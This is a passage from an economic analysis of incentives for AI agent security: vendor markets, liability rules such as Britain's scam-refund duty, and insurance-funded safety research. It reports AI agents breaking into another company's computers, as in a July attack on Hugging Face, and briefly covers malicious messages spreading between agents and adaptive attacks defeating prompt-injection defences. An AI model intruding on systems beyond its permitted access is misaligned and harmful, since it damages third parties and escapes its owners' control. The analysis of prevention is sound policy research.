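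Four start-ups also announced a total of $360 million in funding between 3 August and 3 September, soon after the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public in July. Zenity announced $125 million on 3 August, and Kliger called the attack "an industry-defining moment". A day later, Obsidian Security announced $85 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion in a Reuters story by Sriram. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) and *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reported the other two rounds on 3 September.

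The attack probably did not cause most of this investment, since funding rounds usually take weeks or months to arrange and investors were already moving into AI security. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* gives figures from DataTribe, a cybersecurity investor, on seed deals, which provide a start-up's early money. AI security accounted for close to a quarter of cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter of 2026, before the attack, and more than a third in the third quarter, although the total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly. Most of the AI security companies were working on agents.

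Hugging Face, the victim in July, was a third party. A product that kept OpenAI's agents under control would have protected it, but OpenAI would have had to buy that product. Vendors can therefore protect outsiders when the owner of a dangerous agent fears lawsuits or embarrassment. Kliger described what Zenity prevents more narrowly, as actions that put "the organization, or their clients, or their data at risk".

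Vendors can also pay for research that none of their customers would fund alone. AIR Security, for example, checks the add-ons that agents use, including Model Context Protocol servers, for malicious instructions. Thousands of companies may rely on the same add-on, and AIR can inspect it once and sell the result to all of them. If a study costs $30 and saves each of 20 firms $3, no single firm would fund it, but a vendor could charge each firm $2 and collect $40. Economists call such a product a club good because many customers can share it but the seller can exclude those who don't pay.

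This solution leaves out companies that can't afford the product, and their agents may infect others. It also works only if a customer benefits from the research regardless of what other companies do. A vendor can therefore sell a list of dangerous add-ons, but not a method of preventing shortages that fails unless most manufacturers adopt it.

### Lemons and silver bullets

Even where a product has buyers, they may not be able to tell whether it works. George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, where sellers know more about a car's faults than buyers do. Anderson and Moore applied his analysis to security software.

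Suppose half the products that protect agents are good and worth $100,000 a year to a customer, while the rest are poor and worth $20,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good product costs $70,000 to supply, its makers lose money and leave the market. Once customers realise that only poor products remain, they will pay no more than $20,000. The good products disappear even though customers who could recognise them would have paid more than the $70,000 they cost to supply.

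A vendor that knows its product is good can show it, for example by promising to pay if the product fails. But Ian Grigg argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that security vendors, like their buyers, often don't know whether their products are good. Unlike a car dealer, who can drive the car, a security vendor can't test its product against attackers who will study it and change their methods. A year without a breach may only mean that nobody attacked.

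In Grigg's account, buyers who can't judge quality copy each other. A security manager who bought what everyone else bought has an excuse after a breach, but one who chose something unusual may be fired. Companies therefore settle on a standard set of products and practices and keep to it whether or not it works.

There is some evidence that defences for AI fit Grigg's description. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers seem to have been mistaken rather than dishonest, since they had published their methods for others to test. Most of these defences came from researchers, so the result is weaker evidence about commercial products.

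Professional buyers find the choice hard too. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, which sells and installs other companies' technology, told Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, that his company was still figuring out which start-ups to work with. Care is more optimistic and told Zorz that investors and buyers can tell when a founder has added "AI" to a pitch just to get a meeting. But spotting an empty label is easier than judging whether a genuine detector will stop next year's attacks.

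When companies copy each other's choice of security vendor, many come to depend on the same one, which can create systemic risk. CrowdStrike was a respectable choice for each of its customers, but in July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. A vendor with access to companies' AI agents could cause similar trouble by blocking legitimate actions at all its customers at once.

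Better information about products would help companies protect themselves, and would partly protect their partners too. But it would not create demand for software that restrains purchasing agents, because the first manufacturer to use such software would still be worse off.

### Threats as vendors count them

Buyers also need to know which dangers are common and costly, and they learn much of this from companies that sell protection. One source is surveys of victims, and Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* (2011) how badly these can go wrong. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each answer represents 200,000 people, so one person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Exaggerated answers do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

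Florêncio and Herley found that in many surveys, one or two answers accounted for most of the total. The problem can occur without a biased sponsor, and government surveys had it too. But a vendor has little reason to look for the mistake when it produces an alarming figure.

In 2011 Detica, a security company owned by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, published an estimate with the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. The figure met so much scepticism that the Ministry of Defence asked for an independent study. Ross Anderson and seven colleagues responded with *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which separated criminals' takings from indirect losses and spending on defence. For crimes that depend on the internet, the takings were often tiny compared with the other two. In 2010 one network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's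 spam. Its owners earned roughly $2.7 million from it, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam.

Spam might have been far more profitable without the defences, so these figures do not prove that they were a waste. Anderson and colleagues still concluded that countries should spend less on protection and more on catching criminals. They estimated that Britain spent about $170 million a year on antivirus software and $15 million on policing cybercrime. An arrest protects everyone the criminals might have attacked next, including people who buy no protection, so a vendor cannot easily charge for it.

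Reports about particular attacks are selective in another way. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) compared commercial security firms' reports for 2009 to 2019 with those of independent research centres. Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports, or 13%, discussed targeted attacks on civil society, such as human rights groups and journalists. The independent centres covered such attacks much more often, but some of them exist for that purpose, so their reports don't show the true proportion either. Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab. But the paper also traced three operations against civil society in detail and again found that commercial reporting neglected these victims, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

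Data that vendors sell privately may be just as incomplete. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the warning signs of attack, such as suspicious internet addresses, that two leading vendors supplied to customers. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet on average only 2.5% to 4% of their warning signs for those groups overlapped. Customers seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about gaps in coverage.

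Claims about agent security need the same caution. DataTribe's report, as described by Help Net Security, says that giving agents only the permissions they need reduces security incident rates from more than two-thirds to below 20%. The advice is sensible, but companies that restrict permissions may also be more careful in other ways, and DataTribe invests in cybersecurity companies.

The records of agent security companies are therefore poor evidence of how often honest agents cause trouble together. The component shortage would involve no attacker and no stolen data, so a vendor would have no incident to report. The vendor might have all the purchasing agents' records and never look for the pattern, because no customer had asked about it.

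### What vendors give away

Security vendors also produce work that anyone can use. Zenity, for example, helps lead work on the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a free guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. Two of the ten categories in the first edition, published in December 2025, concern groups of agents: insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others.

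The guide is most useful to an organisation that controls the agents involved. In one of its examples, an attacker misleads a firm's market-analysis agent, and the firm's trading agents then take larger positions. The firm can prevent this by capping what the trading agents may do. If the misled agent belonged to a stranger, the firm could still distrust its messages, but it couldn't repair the agent. A vendor that helps write such a guide gains a reputation and some influence over what customers look for, but it has less reason to include dangers it has no product for.

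Rivals also share information about attacks. Four vendors founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014, and its members must contribute data to receive it. The arrangement works because a warning from one vendor helps another protect its own customers.

Security companies have cooperated more widely in an emergency. The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers and made them check a changing list of internet addresses for instructions. Microsoft, security vendors and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a working group to register or block those addresses before the worm's creators could use them. By April 2009 a new version was generating 50,000 addresses a day. The group's own 2011 review concluded that the group had kept the creators from controlling the network but had failed to clean up the infected machines, millions of which remained.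 Their owners had little reason to act, since the computers mostly worked and the danger was to others.

Vendors have also begun to build common systems for agents. In 2025 Cisco, which sells security and networking products, gave the non-profit Linux Foundation a project called AGNTCY. Its free software helps agents from different companies find each other, prove who they are and exchange messages. This deals directly with risks between organisations, because it makes impostors easier to detect and could help a victim trace an agent to its owner. But it is unlikely to prevent the component shortage, and might speed it up by making it easier for genuine agents to trade.

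The most likely customer for protection against such disruptions is a company that runs a marketplace where agents trade. Visa and Mastercard look for fraud across thousands of banks because they lose business if people stop trusting cards. A marketplace that earned a commission on every sale between agents would also lose money if a panic stopped trade, and it could slow down orders on its own systems without any manufacturer having to slow its orders first. But it might also earn more while the panic lasted, and it could do nothing about manufacturers that bought directly from their suppliers.

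## Has liability made companies prevent harm to others?

Fraudsters who trick people into sending them money need accounts to receive it. Until October 2024, the British bank or payment firm that provided the account usually paid nothing towards the victim's loss, so it had little reason to look for such accounts. It must now pay half of most refunds, and payment firms have since built and bought software to find the accounts. Liability can thus create demand for protection against harm to others.

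Whether liability would also make companies prevent harm between AI agents depends on how similar that harm is to the past cases. In some industries, victims could easily trace the harm to a company that had the money to pay and already knew how to prevent it. In others, at least one of these conditions was missing. The evidence that liability was what made companies prevent harm also varies a good deal in quality.

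### Cash machines and chip cards

American banks, which had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals unless they could prove the customer wrong, suffered less fraud than British banks, which had no such duty. Conditions were good for liability to work because a bank knows whose account has lost money, it can afford the refund, and many of the frauds exploited ordinary carelessness that banks knew how to correct.

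The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled wondering why American banks spent less on security even though they bore more of the losses. Hal Varian suggested only later, in 2000, that the liability rules were the reason, so the pattern he was explaining can't also test that explanation.

American card companies later made a change that comes closer to testing the effect of liability. From October 2015, they made shops that couldn't read chip cards liable for fraud with counterfeit cards. Previously, the bank that issued the card had paid for it. Visa reported that by the end of 2018 this kind of fraud had fallen by 76% at shops that had installed chip readers. That is a large fall, though the figure leaves out shops that hadn't installed them, and other defences were improving too. The new rule spread an existing remedy, since chip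 cards were already common in Europe.

A chip doesn't prevent online fraud with a stolen card number. In Britain, which adopted chips earlier, this kind of fraud now accounts for most card fraud losses. According to Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026), purchases made without showing the card accounted for £423.5 million, or 71%, of the £594.9 million lost in 2025. Total losses were still slightly below the £620.6 million of 2019.

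### Britain's duty to refund scam victims

In an authorised payment scam, the victim approves the transfer, for example because a caller posing as the bank's fraud team said the money was in danger. Most large British banks had signed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023, signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms refunded 17%.

The duty that began in October 2024 applies to both groups. The victim's payment firm must normally refund up to £85,000 within five business days, and the firm that received the money pays half. The victim's firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless they were vulnerable. The duty does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

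The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in the last nine months of 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

The duty took effect for every firm on the same day, so the evaluators had no unaffected firms for comparison. They relied partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where rates had been highest. This is some evidence that the duty reduced fraud, but firms with unusually high rates in one year often have lower rates the next anyway.

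The firms' actions are better evidence. Firms that had never signed the code faced the largest new bills for their customers' losses and were more likely to make substantial changes. One described the duty as "the main driver behind the investment" in new machine-learning models and a system for holding suspicious payments. It lost about half as much as it had forecast. Firms that had signed the code already refunded many of their own customers, but now also had to pay when their accounts received money from fraud. One told the evaluators that it would not otherwise have made major changes to its controls on those accounts at that time. The firms reported this themselves, but they had little reason to overstate the effect of a rule that costs them money.

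The benefits are less certain. Frontier Economics estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. It thought scams not yet reported might add another £18 million to the benefit. But scams involving payments abroad, which the duty doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. If the duty caused all of that rise, the net result, including the £18 million, is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thought the true effect was probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown.

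More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised payment scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. That figure comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a scam when a firm closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so a rise in claims can reflect older fraud. Frontier Economics used this delay to explain a similar rise in 2025. The delay explains less of the 2026 rise, because more of the claims should now concern payments made after the duty began.

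Victims at least get more of their money back. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses within Britain, and the Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), puts the share at 88% over the first 18 months for losses that the duty covers.

The duty did less to make firms work together. Some firms told Frontier Economics that they now cooperated more on individual cases but still struggled to share data in real time. Sharing data is worth little until most firms take part, and it costs small firms more relative to what they gain. Attempts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled. Firms also reported fewer measures to stop stolen money from being moved on than to stop the first payment. This fits the incentives, since the duty imposes costs on the firm that receives the victim's payment but not on firms that receive the money later.

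The duty also doesn't cover everyone who could prevent a scam. About two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), but the platforms pay no part of the refunds under this rule. The figure comes from UK Finance, whose members want others to share the cost of refunds. Even so, a platform could remove the false advertisement, while a bank can only question a customer whom the fraudster has already persuaded.

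### Oil spills after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limit on shipowners' liability for spills in American waters from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million for larger tankers. The limit did not apply in cases of gross negligence. Owners had to show that they could pay up to the limit, which made them less likely to be unable to pay for the damage from all but the largest spills. The Act also required tankers and barges to have double hulls, so that a collision could break the outer hull without releasing oil.

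The double-hull requirement took effect gradually between 1995 and 2015, which helps to separate its effect from liability's. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found 18 spills of more than a million gallons from tankers and barges between 1973 and 1990, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had continued to occur at random about once a year, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1%. The double-hull requirement had barely begun by then, so it cannot explain the improvement.

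But along with the change in liability, ports inspected ships more strictly, and the Act required owners to plan and train for spills. The Council heard that owners had become more careful because of their liability and the cost of insurance, but it had only anecdotes to support this. It could not even tell whether the ships visiting American ports had improved, because the Coast Guard's inspection records for 1990 left out how many ships it had inspected.

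The largest estimate comes from Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*. They modelled the number of spills each year from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, the price of oil and the share of tankers with double hulls. Spills over 10,000 gallons were about 63% less common after the Act took effect in 1991, not counting any effect of double hulls. For all spills over 1,000 gallons, their results imply a fall of about 45%.

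This estimate includes the effects of every lasting change in 1991, including inspections and audits as well as liability. The number of spills was already falling before the Act, and the model has no separate term for a long-running trend, such as steady improvements in navigation. With only 29 years of data, such a trend would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the law.

Glen (2010), in *Modelling the impact of double hull technology on oil spill numbers*, found that changes in regulation had no significant effect on spills between 1970 and 2005. Glen used worldwide figures from the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, so an effect limited to American waters could easily have disappeared in the total. The federation counted about nine spills a year of more than 700 tonnes in the 1980s and eight a year in the 1990s, a much smaller fall than Homan and Steiner found for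 the United States. The comparison is rough because 700 tonnes is far more than 10,000 gallons, but it suggests that something specific to American waters helped.

Double hulls further reduced oil spillage. In *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, Yip, Talley and Jin found that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges, based on accidents that the Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. Shipowners might not have bought double hulls voluntarily, even under the new liability rules, because a double hull raises the cost of every voyage and most ships never have a large spill.

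Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported soon after the Act that tanker owners were trying to shield themselves from potentially unlimited liability, and that industry officials thought some of the owners' methods could cause more spills. The later figures suggest that any such increase was smaller than the improvement.

Many oil companies already inspected tankers before hiring them, and in the 1990s they also began putting their inspection reports into a common database that ports and other companies could use. Each company had already paid for its own inspections, and sharing saved it from repeating those of others. The National Research Council saw the growing reliance on safety records as an indirect result of the Act. The database was closer to a public good than anything the British banks produced, but it contained information about individual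 ships, not new ways to prevent spills.

### Deaths at work

Workers' compensation makes American employers pay for injuries at work, usually through insurance, even when the employer was not at fault. An injured worker knows whom to claim from, and the insurer has the money to pay. A large employer's premiums rise if its workers have more accidents than expected, so it can save money by fitting guards to machines or training staff.

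In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated that deaths at work would be over 20% more common without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths at work to examine whether death rates varied with the level of benefits. Deaths are a better measure than injuries because higher benefits may encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored.

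Every state already had workers' compensation in 1982, so Moore and Viscusi could not observe a state without it. They estimated the 20% figure by extrapolating from the effect of higher and lower benefits to no benefits at all. States with generous benefits may also differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions.

Most states adopted workers' compensation in the 1910s, and the results depended on the industry. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery accidents fell, but Price Fishback found in 1987 that deaths in coal mines rose. Making mine owners pay for accidents did not help much because they could not easily supervise miners, who worked in small groups spread through a mine. Miners were also paid by the ton, and the prospect of compensation may have led them to spend less time on safety and more on digging.

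Workers, unlike strangers, can ask for higher wages to do dangerous work or look for another job, so employers had some reason to prevent accidents even before the law changed. A company whose supplies run out because of other companies' AI agents has no such bargaining power over the agents' owners.

### Does liability lead to research?

Most of the precautions in these cases already existed. Companies adopted chip readers, safety guards and ship inspections sooner or more widely because somebody had to pay for the harm. Neglected problems in multi-agent safety often have no existing remedy, so it matters whether liability also leads companies to look for new remedies.

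Liability sometimes makes companies prevent harm to others. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers with different liability costs in the early 1980s. At the average cost, liability raised the share of sales spent on research and development by 15%. At very high costs, it lowered that share. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing methods. This makes sense because American courts had become more willing to hold companies liable for dangerous designs, so a company could save money by finding a safer one.

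The study doesn't establish that liability caused all of the increase. Makers of complicated products may have both higher liability costs and more need for research. Viscusi and Moore also counted all product research, including work unrelated to safety.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after the press reported in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. They compared patents for CT scanners with patents for similar devices, before and after the reports. Companies patented more ways to reduce the radiation dose and brought more new products to market. The pressure came from alarmed patients and hospitals as well as from possible lawsuits. Each manufacturer could reduce the danger by changing its own scanner, and hospitals would pay for the improvement.

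Frontier Economics found that the duty to refund fraud victims had given British payment firms a stronger commercial reason to invest in anti-fraud technology, and some firms developed new detection models. A firm that builds a better model keeps most of the benefit because it has fewer refunds to pay. The duty does not give a firm a reason to fund a study that would save its competitors as much money as it saves the firm.

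### Suppliers and vaccine makers that left

In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon. Many broke apart and damaged patients' bones. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the few cents' worth of Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost it far more than it could have earned from the material. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants threatened other suppliers at about the same time, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted their sales.

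Galasso and Luo studied the consequences in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of similar materials did not change significantly, presumably because medical implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

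The comparison is strong because the lawsuits were unexpected and developers of the other devices faced many of the same economic conditions. But it counts all implant patents, and some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous. The suppliers that left also had little ability to improve safety, since they did not design the implants.

Liability also drove companies to stop supplying a vaccine that saved lives. The vaccine protected American children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but some parents blamed it for brain damage. Lawsuits against its makers rose from one in 1979 to 255 in 1986. The price of a dose rose from about 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and the largest maker set aside $8 of that for liability. Two of the vaccine's three suppliers stopped distributing it in 1984, although one later resumed. Supplies ran so short that health officials advised doctors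 to postpone booster doses for older children.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe a covered vaccine has injured them must first seek compensation from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. They do not have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The Act also protects manufacturers from many lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that people cannot sue over the design of a covered vaccine if the manufacturer prepared it properly and gave proper warnings.

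Lawsuits against vaccine makers were a poor guide to the harm the vaccine had done, since later research did not support the claim that it caused lasting brain damage. The makers were easy to identify, and any lack of assets was a lesser problem. A vaccine also protects unvaccinated people, by making them less likely to meet an infected person, but the maker can't charge them for this. A company that must pay for possible harm to strangers but earns nothing from benefiting others may produce too little, even if courts judge every injury correctly.

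The lawsuits do not seem to have produced a safer vaccine either. Japanese government researchers had already developed one with fewer side effects, and Japan began to use it in 1981. American regulators approved such a vaccine for infants in 1996, ten years after Congress limited the lawsuits.

Limiting liability may have encouraged some kinds of research. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examines three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 Act. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases became about 2.5 times as common, compared with trials for similar diseases that the policies did not affect. There was no similar increase in the research that comes before human testing, so the companies seem to have developed ideas that were already available. The study does not show how much of the increase in trials was due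 to the limits on liability.

### Which harms between agents resemble card fraud?

The closest parallel for AI agents is a fraudster who tricks someone's shopping agent into paying for goods that do not exist. Payment firms can identify the accounts involved, and each loss is small enough for them to refund. They already know useful precautions, such as limiting what an agent can spend, checking the name on the receiving account and delaying unusual payments.

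Frequent losses also let a company find out whether its precautions work. Suppose payment firms see 40,000 scam payments in a month and introduce a check that stops 5% of them. The monthly total falls by 2,000, about ten times the variation expected by chance if the scams are independent. But if a disaster occurs once every ten years on average, it would take many decades to tell whether a precaution had halved the risk.

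| Harm | Could a victim trace it to someone who must pay? | Could that party pay? | Do companies know a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster tricks an agent into making a payment | Usually, if payment firms must give refunds | Yes | Yes, for many scams |
| One developer's agents break into another company's computers | Often, after some delay | Usually, if the developer is large | Partly, such as isolating agents during tests |
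| A malicious message spreads through many companies' agents | The last sender, but perhaps not the first | It varies | Partly, such as refusing untrusted instructions |
| Purchasing agents cause a component shortage | No | Perhaps together, but not individually | No |

Existing payment rules may not clearly cover payments made by agents. Britain's duty covers customers who are tricked into authorising a payment. If a customer authorises an agent to shop and a fraudster deceives only the agent, a payment firm might argue that the duty doesn't apply. Other British rules require refunds for payments that the customer did not authorise, but the firm could say that the customer authorised the agent. Legislators could settle this without new research.

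A break-in such as the attack on Hugging Face is more like an oil spill because it is rare, the damage may be large, and victims can usually find the owner eventually. Strict liability would give a developer good reason to use precautions it already knows, such as cutting its agents off from the internet during dangerous tests. Regulators would need to start recording incidents and the number of tests now to find out later whether liability helped. The Coast Guard's missing inspection figures made it much harder to judge whether liability helped with tankers.

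The British duty suggests a way to deal with malicious messages between agents. A retailer whose agent infects a supplier's agent is in much the same position as a bank that holds a fraudster's account, because most of the loss falls on another company or its customers. If the retailer had to pay half of the supplier's loss, it would have more reason to stop its agent from sending such messages. The supplier would bear the other half, so it would still have reason to screen incoming messages.

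This would work less well over a long chain. Suppose the supplier's agent passes the message to a carrier, whose agent passes it to a warehouse. If each company pays only for the next company's loss, the retailer ignores the damage to the carrier and the warehouse. If the retailer must pay for all the damage that follows, a small mistake could bankrupt it. Investigators would also need records from every company in the chain, and the British firms' difficulty in sharing data suggests that liability alone would not get companies to provide them.

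The component shortage is the case least like card fraud. If a court made all the manufacturers pay, each could reduce its liability by using purchasing agents less. That might prevent some shortages, but the manufacturers would lose the benefits of faster buying, and no one would learn from it how to make the agents safe as a group.

Broad liability could also drive away people who supply small but important parts of an agent, as it drove away the suppliers of implant materials. Someone who publishes a free tool for connecting agents to databases earns nothing from the companies that use it. If victims could sue that person whenever an agent misused the tool, he or she would sensibly withdraw it. A large foundation model provider has more reason than DuPont had to stay in the market and make its product safer, at least against the dangers it can reduce on its own, because agents are central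 to its business and it can change how its models behave.

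## Have insurers paid for safety research that companies would not?

A company that might have to pay for harm usually buys liability insurance, which moves much of the cost to an insurer. The company may then take less care, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer pays for accidents at many companies, so it gains when a danger those companies share gets smaller. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gets only part of the benefit, while an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gets much more of it.

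In the earlier example, a study costs 10 and saves each of 20 firms 3. An insurer that covered these losses for eight of the firms would save 24 in claims.

The insurer might not keep the 24. Suppose the saving from each of the eight firms is 1 a year for three years. The insurer has already fixed this year's premiums, so it keeps the first year's saving of 8. By next year its rivals have read the study and offer the firms cheaper cover. The insurer has to match them, so it has spent 10 to gain 8. It would have gained more than it spent if it had 12 customers, and so would the insurers as a group if they had shared the cost. This helps explain why insurers have often done safety research through joint institutes.

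Insurers also have cheaper ways to deal with a growing danger. They can raise premiums, as cyber insurers did after an unexpected wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, doubling or tripling what many customers paid. Or they can exclude the danger from their policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects and commercial flights then stopped until the government stepped in.

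### Electricity, cars and anaesthesia

In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with the new fire hazards of electrical equipment. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. Every insurer could use the results of a single test, and insurers and shops came to look for the mark. Building codes later required certified equipment.

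Trout and colleagues offer a modern example of UL's effect. In 1996 UL published a standard for a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical sparks and cuts the power, and the American electrical code required such breakers from 1999. Government engineers thought the breakers could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though home fires in general also became less common. Insurers no longer fund UL, so the breaker is better evidence that an institute can outlive its founders' support than that insurers pay for research.

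The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance services and would gain if insurers took the advice. Most of the figures below for cars and anaesthesia come from the same work, so other explanations for them are worth considering.

Car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. It crash-tests cars, publishes ratings and has pressed manufacturers to fit automatic emergency braking, which also protects people outside the car. In a rollover, the risk of death or serious injury is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. Federal standards also rose, partly because better designs made stricter rules practical, so the effects of the ratings and the standards are hard to separate.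 Trout and colleagues also credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, though much of that fall came before the institute existed.

Anaesthesia is the best example of insurers' records leading to new knowledge. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling files of settled claims, an effort that became the Closed Claims Project. About one patient in 10,000 died from anaesthesia at that time, so a hospital that treated 10,000 patients a year would see about one such death annually, too few to reveal a pattern. The pooled files showed what kept going wrong, and the society used them to write better rules. Doctors who followed the rules paid 15% to 25% less for insurance.

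By the 1990s the death rate had fallen tenfold, to about one in 100,000. Better monitoring equipment reached hospitals in the same years, so the project can't have caused the whole fall. Deaths and permanent brain damage had also fallen from 56% of claims to 32%, though possibly only because patients made more claims for minor injuries. Still, the project overcame an obstacle that multi-agent safety also faces, which is that no single organisation sees enough failures to learn from them.

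### Nuclear insurers before and after Three Mile Island

American electricity companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants without insurance, which insurers did not want to sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plants to carry insurance, channelled liability so that it was clear whose policy would pay, and provided government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers pooled their funds to provide the insurance through what is now American Nuclear Insurers.

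The pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect and rate each plant, and the rating can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index. So the insurers could tell better plants from worse ones, but this does not prove that the surcharges made any plant safer.

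Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report at the time had said once in 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so the figure may reflect the insurers' caution more than their knowledge.

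The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened at an insured and inspected plant. It frightened the public so badly that every operator suffered, and operators began to see themselves as "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and shares good practice. They also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover damage to their plants. A plant must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections now affect its premium. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold, though federal regulation also tightened after the accident.

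Shared liability alone had not produced this cooperation. Since 1975 the law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after the accident had happened. According to Trout, the operators did not create an effective body to police each other until they had lived through a disaster and were paying premiums in advance. But the same common interest led other plant owners to press for a settlement when Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to emerge.

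### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of cyber insurance once expected it to work as fire insurance had. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* described in 2006 how companies would improve their security to earn lower premiums, while insurers would look for the best ways to measure that security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, judge that insurers' efforts were "largely ineffective in reducing policyholders' overall exposure to cyber risk".

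They blame poor information and competition. Companies hid most attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a weak guide to future ones. Because closer inspection might drive customers to a rival, insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. After an attack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes kept investigators' findings off the record so that nobody could use them in court. That protected the customer from lawsuits but made it harder to learn which precautions worked.

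Economic models suggest that insurance can make a network less secure. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes several in which insurance lowers each customer's costs but also reduces security. A company that can recover its losses has less reason to protect itself, so it infects its partners more often. In another model, insurance improves security if customers perceive the risk in a particular way. These results are theoretical and do not measure what real companies did.

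Trout and colleagues are more favourable. They cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They also point out that some insurers do much better than others. The best quarter of American cyber insurers pay out about 29% of their premiums in claims on average, and the gap between them and the worst quarter widened during the ransomware wave.

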